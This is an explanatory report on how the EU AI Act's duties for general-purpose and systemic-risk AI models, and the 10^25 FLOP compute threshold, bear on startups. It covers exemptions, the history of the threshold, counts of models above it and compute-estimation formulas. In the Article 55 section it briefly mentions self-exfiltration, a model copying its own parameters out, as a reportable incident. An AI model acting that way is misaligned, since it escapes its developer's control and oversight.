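# How the EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models reach startups

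## What does the EU AI Act ask of companies that make general-purpose AI models?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models on which companies build many of those products.

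Chapter V of the Act sets two tiers of duties. Companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must, as a rule, document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act calls these upper-tier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short, and presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is one of them. This threshold applies regardless of company size, so a startup of a few dozen people with enough money for computing time can owe the same duties as Google or OpenAI.

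The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Chapter V through a department called the AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the chapter. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that interprets the chapter differently should expect to have to defend its interpretation.

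### Which models and companies the Act covers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model, and a company that makes both is responsible for both.

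The definition contains no number, which makes it hard for a small company to apply to itself. The Commission decided that a precise list of qualifying tasks was not feasible, so it adopted a rule of thumb. Under its guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The figure builds on recital 98, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and 10^23 FLOP is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but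 raised it after deciding that the smallest of its reference models, built by academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent what the Act should cover.

The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. The European Commission also excludes models that only play chess, forecast weather, sharpen images or compose music. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still count if, in exceptional cases, it is competent at a wide range of tasks. A startup can therefore spend heavily on training a narrow scientific or audio model and stay outside Chapter V. One with a fairly modest language model is covered, because the 10^23 FLOP threshold is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

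The duties fall on the provider. This is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company that releases a model is still the provider if it hired a contractor to build the model or uploads it to a repository that someone else hosts. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would look at each case.

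"Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under the guidelines, a model can be supplied through a download, an application programming interface (a connection through which other software calls the model), a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. The provider's location makes no difference. A developer outside the EU can even become a provider because a customer builds its model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, but then the customer becomes the provider. A European startup that builds its product on a foreign model with such an exclusion in its terms would take on the provider's duties for that model.

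A company that uses its model only internally may be exempt from the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model does not count as on the market if its maker uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

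### The two tiers of duties

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

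| Duty | Any general-purpose AI model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities (Article 53) | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers (Article 54) | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
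| Notice to the Commission (Article 52) | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Article 55) | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 55) | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware (Article 55) | No | Yes |

The lower tier mostly requires record-keeping. The technical file covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing resources and energy used, and the provider gives it to the AI Office on request. The second set of documents is for companies that want to build on the model, and the European Commission expects providers to supply it without waiting for a request. It must tell those companies enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties under the Act. The copyright policy must include a way to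 find and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining of their work. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires providers to use a template from the AI Office for the public summary of training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing the model there.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious security breaches among these incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters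 and cases where a model copies its own parameters out ("self-exfiltration"). The provider must also protect the model and the machines that hold it.

These duties last for the model's whole life. In the European Commission's reading, that life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, and it remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it. Providers must assess risks throughout, with more thorough rounds at regular intervals and before key decisions. They can develop some safeguards once and apply them to all their models. The guidelines call for measures proportionate to the systemic risks, so a startup and a large company with equally risky models start from the same expectation.

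Either kind of provider can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means that it must justify to the Commission.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from three of the lower-tier duties: preparing the two sets of documentation and appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. These two duties remain because publishing a model's parameters makes the model itself transparent but reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

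The label "open" is not enough to qualify. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if one of these rights is missing the exemption fails. The licence may require users to credit the author or to share derivatives on comparable terms. It may also contain proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The guidelines name several terms that disqualify a licence:

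- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model
- an extra licence for users above a certain scale
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The provider must also publish the parameters, information on the architecture, and enough information on usage for others to integrate the model.

A provider can also lose the exemption by monetising the model. Monetisation includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, and offering the model solely on the provider's own platform for a fee or alongside paid advertising. It also includes requiring users to hand over personal data, unless the data are used only for the model's security. A provider can sell optional support or a premium version with extra features without losing the exemption, as long as the model itself stays free and usable without them. Under the guidelines, payments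 between microenterprises, the smallest class of firm, do not count as monetisation either.

A startup that publishes its model's parameters and makes its money from consulting can rely on the open-source exemption, while one that sells commercial licences to the same parameters cannot. Neither can rely on it once the model is a systemic-risk model. The developer must then meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 54, as well as those in Article 55. This adds more new obligations for an open-source developer than for a closed one, which already had to keep the documentation.

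### When the duties apply

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. During that first year it could already decide which models belonged in the upper tier. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines treat a model and its provider's later updates as one model, so the extra time also covers updates. Providers of these older models need not retrain them where that is impossible or would impose a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

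The European Commission also promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. Startups are more likely than established laboratories to fit that description. But the promise is about how the AI Office will treat newcomers, so a large company new to the field could also invoke it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models. Its best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring or in regulated products such as medical devices. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

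### What company size changes

The Act contains concessions for smaller companies, and the Omnibus added to them. These concessions depend on two definitions. Under the EU's standard definition of 2003, which the Council of the EU (2025) summarises, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million.

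For small mid-caps, the amended AI Act refers to the Commission's Recommendation of May 2025, which has a limit of 750 staff. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) reports a provisional deal on higher limits of 1,000 staff, €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, but that deal concerns a different package of laws, known as Omnibus IV. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Statement* (2025) describes the higher limits as "strictly limited" to that package.

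A startup's headcount and turnover can include those of its investors. Under the 2003 SME definition, an outside company that holds between 25% and 50% of a startup's capital or votes is normally a "partner enterprise", and the startup must add that company's staff and turnover to its own in proportion to the stake. A company that holds a majority of the votes, or otherwise controls the startup, is a "linked enterprise", and its figures count in full. For example, if a corporation with 30,000 employees owns 30% of a startup with 100 employees, the startup is treated as having 9,100 employees and is not an SME. Venture capital funds, universities and institutional investors can hold up to 50% without having their figures added, provided they do not control the startup.

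The main concession to small providers of general-purpose AI models is in recital 109, which calls for compliance that takes account of the provider's size and for simplified ways for SMEs, including startups, to comply without excessive cost. Recitals guide how authorities and courts read a law but do not bind on their own, and Articles 53 to 55 do not lighten any duty for small providers. An SME can therefore use recital 109 to argue for a shorter document or a simpler procedure, but not to argue that a duty does not apply.

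The other concessions mostly concern high-risk AI systems, and they include most of what the Omnibus changed for small mid-caps. Like SMEs, these companies may now use a simplified form for technical documentation. They can run a quality management system (the internal procedures that keep a product compliant) in proportion to their size. They also get a lower ceiling on certain fines and priority access to any EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI systems before release. SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises may now simplify parts of their quality management systems further, but small mid-caps may not. When the European Commission proposed the extension to small mid-caps, it estimated that 8,250 more companies would benefit. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reason, which was that a growing company should not face the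 rules for large enterprises as soon as it stops being an SME.

Very little of this affects Chapter V. The lower ceiling applies to fines under Article 99, but providers of general-purpose AI models face fines under Article 101, which the EU did not amend. The Omnibus changed one provision on codes of practice in Chapter V, removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a startup that sells a chatbot built on its own model will usually deal with one authority for both.

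The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 and 52, which set the rules for classifying a model as having systemic risk, and neither SMEs nor small mid-caps get a higher threshold. A laboratory that grows past 250 staff can no longer rely directly on recital 109, which mentions SMEs but not small mid-caps.

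## Why is the line drawn at 10^25 FLOP, and what does it catch now?

Lawmakers agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when very few models had used that much computation in training. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes it as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The figure was unchanged in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the computation that models use when they answer. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development.

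### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Ideally a regulator would classify a model by what it can do, but that can't be tested before the model is trained. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand from the planned size of the model and its dataset. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued a few months after the deal that training compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight.

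The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), later commissioned a study of the threshold. That study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), adds that outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing how the model works. It also argues that the metric is hard to game, since a developer that cuts training compute to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that in practice regulators still depend on figures that companies report about themselves.

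The link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, parameters and computation. Across 231 language models in Epoch AI's data, larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting the next piece of text. But Erben and colleagues report that compute does not reliably predict how well a model does on any single task, because later training techniques can matter more.

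Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, then choosing safety measures based on the evaluations that follow. The Act goes further by requiring the provider of a model above the threshold to meet all the duties of Article 55 unless the provider successfully contests the classification.

The threshold also works as a rough test of spending, so most startups never come near it. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million. Differences like this are one reason not to set the threshold in euros, as there is no standard way to decide whether a model's cost includes salaries or earlier experiments. Computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum would buy a larger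 model each year.

Lawmakers could instead have used benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Benchmarks measure capability more directly than training compute does, but only after training, and the results can change with the wording of the questions. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose.

The Act does not say how lawmakers arrived at 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues say only that they probably wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time. The AI researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither this threshold nor the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked US executive order has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators need to explain their reasoning better, and propose setting the threshold by how many top models it captures.

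### The 2023 negotiation

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed binding obligations for developers of "foundation models", which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied heavily on the proposal. But Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, says the lobbying that "tipped the scales" came from two European startups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

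Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department, and they also dined with President Macron. Over the summer, it opened a lobbying office in Brussels. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs, took charge of Mistral's EU relations. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Its lobbying papers argued that the EU should regulate AI applications rather than the models themselves.

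Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same argument publicly on 16 November, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He compared a language model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware but do not regulate C. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. The comparison is weakest for the dangers that Article 55 addresses. If a model can help someone build a weapon, that ability comes from its training, and companies that build products on the model may be unable to remove it.

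Within days, the press reported on a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would carry no sanctions at first. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that leaving foundation models out of the law would badly weaken it.

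Negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December, after 36 hours of talks. Providers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and only those with models above a compute threshold would have stricter ones. Parliament lost most of the obligations it had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. The three governments that wanted self-regulation did not get it, because both tiers are binding and breaches can lead to fines.

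Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold, which was probably a slight undercount. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced two days before lawmakers agreed on the threshold, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup was already at the threshold by then too. The American company Inflection AI had announced in November 2023 that its Inflection-2 model used 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the same figure.

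As far as anyone knew, Mistral had no model above the threshold at the time, and Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final text was "perfectly manageable for us". It is unclear how much Mistral influenced that text. Corporate Europe Observatory documents meetings and a French position that moved in the startups' direction, but this evidence doesn't establish what France would have done without the meetings. Techzine reported in December 2023 that EU officials denied writing the rules with certain companies in mind. Any exemption Mistral had did not last long. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

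### What a compute threshold can miss

Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B. It was much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but matched or beat it on many benchmarks, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Better algorithms and data had made up for its smaller size. As these improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold.

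Erben and colleagues accept this, but reply that leading developers have tended to spend their efficiency gains on even larger models, so the most capable ones still stand out by their training compute. They add that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The trend toward larger models may not hold, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large AI companies put much of their computation into experiments with training methods. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

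A developer can also use an existing model to make a new one more capable. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and someone else has already paid for most of the computation behind those outputs. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. These methods are particularly attractive to startups, which have less money for computation.

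Careful accounting can address part of this. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher model's compute when it produces training signals specifically for the new model, but not the compute used to make a general dataset that anyone could reuse. Under their proposal, a startup that trains on a ready-made dataset of another model's answers would count only its own training compute. The Commission's guidelines have their own counting rules.

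The hardest objection to answer concerns computation after the main training run. Developers used to spend almost all their training compute on pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one later stage of training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on later stages, and the gains in reasoning were disproportionately large. These later stages count towards the threshold because they are part of training. But a reasoning model also does better when it computes for longer on each question, and that computation does not count.

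Erben and colleagues deliberately exclude the compute used to run a model because that use happens downstream of the developer. This reason is not very convincing for a company that runs its own chatbot and decides how long the model runs before it answers. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, providers should consider the computing resources available when the model is in use. A startup therefore has to consider them once its model is in the upper tier, even though they don't count in the compute test that put it there.

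### How many models exceed it now

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list of models above 10^25 FLOP. It contains 33 models from 12 developers, so counts of "a dozen" developers and "over 30" models can both be right. Its text and newest entries date from mid-2025.

| Developer | Models on the list | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
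| OpenAI | 8 (4 without a figure) | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 (4 without a figure) | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

Few developers publish their training compute. Where possible, Epoch AI estimates it from the parameter count and dataset size, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Otherwise, it often infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and as speculative for ten.

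Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known training compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that they are above it.

The list also differs from the set of models the Act covers. It is worldwide, and some of the 12 developers may not offer their models in the EU. It includes models that newer ones have replaced and one that was still in training, Llama 4 Behemoth. It is best read as a rough minimum for the number of models worldwide that crossed the threshold by December 2026.

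Forecasts of how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with confidence intervals that run from 25 to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a narrower range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts show the number rising quickly if the threshold stays where it is.

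The number of companies matters more for the AI Office's workload, and the change there is less clear. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and Epoch AI's count of 12 developers is within that range. But the experts warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. If many of those come from companies new to the list, a code written for the largest laboratories will apply to firms its drafters did not have in mind.

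### How the Commission can change it

The European Commission can change the number without a new law. The EU AI Act's *Article 51*, paragraph 3, requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under powers in an existing law. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

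The word "shall" obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the Commission judges when that is, with no automatic formula. The law gives two examples of developments to consider, and they can support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leaders.

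The Commission first has to decide what the threshold is for. It should fall over time if its purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, but rise if its purpose is to follow the most advanced models. The Act's wording fits the second purpose better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and newer models raise that standard. There is some reason to prefer the first purpose too, since a dangerous capability does not become harmless when a newer model overtakes it. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt in the meantime, for instance by using other AI models for defence.

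In 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how much a developer could do with limited computation, the law firm Pinsent Masons was already describing the choice between raising and lowering the threshold. It said that raising it would fit the EU's efforts to cut regulatory burdens, while lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved. It added that the Commission could also use its power to designate individual models.

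The JRC's technical work, published in October 2025, consists of six studies by outside experts, who worked closely with the AI Office. The studies do not represent the Commission's position (Joint Research Centre, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

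They also suggest reviews twice a year, or continuous assessment by a dedicated body. The Commission could publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall, so developers can plan. A training run typically takes two to six months, and a company that starts training a model below the threshold needs to know the model will still be below it when training ends.

Two of the other studies cover measures other than compute. One, in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The other, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used. The Act would allow either to supplement the compute threshold. Reach could be the easier criterion for a startup, because a capable model with few users would score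 low on it.

In February 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Work on the systemic-risk criteria was among the items it moved down the list. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have drafted or adopted a delegated act to change it.

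### What a threshold of 10^26 would mean for startups

By Epoch AI's estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt every smaller company on the list from the presumption. Mistral's highest estimate is about a fifth of that threshold, Zhipu's is just over a third and Inflection's is a tenth. Only xAI and Anthropic have models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI and Google would very probably remain covered too, because of models that have no published figure or are newer than the list.

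A smaller increase would have almost the same effect on startups. Erben and colleagues discuss the option of keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That run is now Grok 4's, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the highest estimate for Mistral. Mistral and the others would return to the lower tier, and could use the open-source exemption again if they met its conditions.

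The main argument for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that it would restore the original scope. When lawmakers agreed on the present threshold, the largest known model had used about five times that much compute. Grok 4 used about five times 10^26 FLOP. A training run at 10^26 FLOP would also cost ten times as much as one at the present threshold, or hundreds of millions of euros on the Commission's estimate. A company that can afford this needs less protection from compliance costs. The AI Office has limited staff, and their time is probably better spent on the most capable models than on one that was at the frontier in 2023.

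The argument against raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP starts from GPT-4, the model lawmakers had in mind when they created the upper tier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup that used four times as much with 2026 methods would very probably build a more capable model, but under the higher threshold it would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to discover it and make the case itself, work that now falls on the provider. Raising the threshold would therefore help startups partly by giving the AI Office less information about them.

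The Commission could also keep the number and narrow its effects. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, and a public statement that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. Both would preserve the duty to notify. But a startup would still have to prepare a case and wait for an answer, a burden it would not have if its model were below the threshold.

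Raising the threshold once would not limit the number of models it captures for long. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset about 17 months of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. If that forecast is right, a threshold of 10^26 would capture about as many models by then as 10^25 did in mid-2025, and more than 200 by 2030.

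## How does a company work out whether its training crosses the line?

Under the EU AI Act, each provider has to work out how much computation went into its own model. Article 51 sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but gives no method for measuring computation. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines lists what to count and gives two formulas for estimating it. A company far from the threshold needs only a rough calculation. The detailed rules matter when a company is close to it, because a single batch of training data can determine whether its model crosses.

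### What counts

Recital 111 of the Act defines cumulative compute as covering work intended to make a model more capable "prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission thought a complete list was not feasible because training methods change so quickly. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts.

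| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and any later training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Training models whose parameters the company merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
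| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is narrower. It includes only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a provider leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Synthetic data is training material that an algorithm, usually another AI model, has produced. If the data is not public, the company must count the computation that produced it, including any data it threw away. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. The company also counts the computation for training on the data, as it would with any other text.

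The Commission exempted only publicly accessible data, on the grounds that a company may be unable to tell such data apart from other public material. This is stricter than the rule that Erben and colleagues proposed, which would leave out reusable datasets whether or not they are public. They acknowledged that recital 111 weighs against their proposal because it names synthetic data generation.

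A company that distils a larger "parent" model leaves out the compute used to train the parent. It still has to count the compute used to run the parent to produce non-public training data, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to companies' questions. This favours startups that distil other models, because running a model to produce a dataset usually takes far less compute than training it did.

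Merging is less favourable, because a company that combines the parameters of several models, or starts training from existing parameters, must include the compute that trained them. Suppose a startup separately trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines them into one larger model. Under the guidelines, its count starts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, here 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

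The annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The compute used to update the parameters clearly counts, and the compute used for the attempts should too, since they are non-public data that the model generates for its own training. Leaving out the attempts could miss most of the compute. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing itself, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues.

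### Estimating from the model's architecture

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. For large language models that use all their parameters at every step, known as dense models, the Commission gives this approximation:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training.

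The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

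A company has to count a token every time the model processes it. In another of the Commission's examples, the dataset had only 61 billion tokens, but the model went through it 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. The guidelines give no separate formula for these models, but their general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and inactive parameters add almost no operations. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft, specified in a footnote that only active parameters should be counted, and Erben and colleagues recommend the same. For example, a model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP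 to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total parameters by mistake would give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's figure is about 6% lower. A company that trains mainly on very long documents would need the more detailed calculation.

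### Estimating from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs):

**C = N × L × H × U**

- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve.

In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses different types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

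Utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, is the hardest value to get right. A chip can run constantly and still achieve less than half its peak speed, because it spends time moving data or waiting for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so a company that guesses could be wrong by a factor of three.

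The peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the company must use the peak for the format it trained in. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so switching to 8-bit training may save a startup time and money but doesn't change its count.

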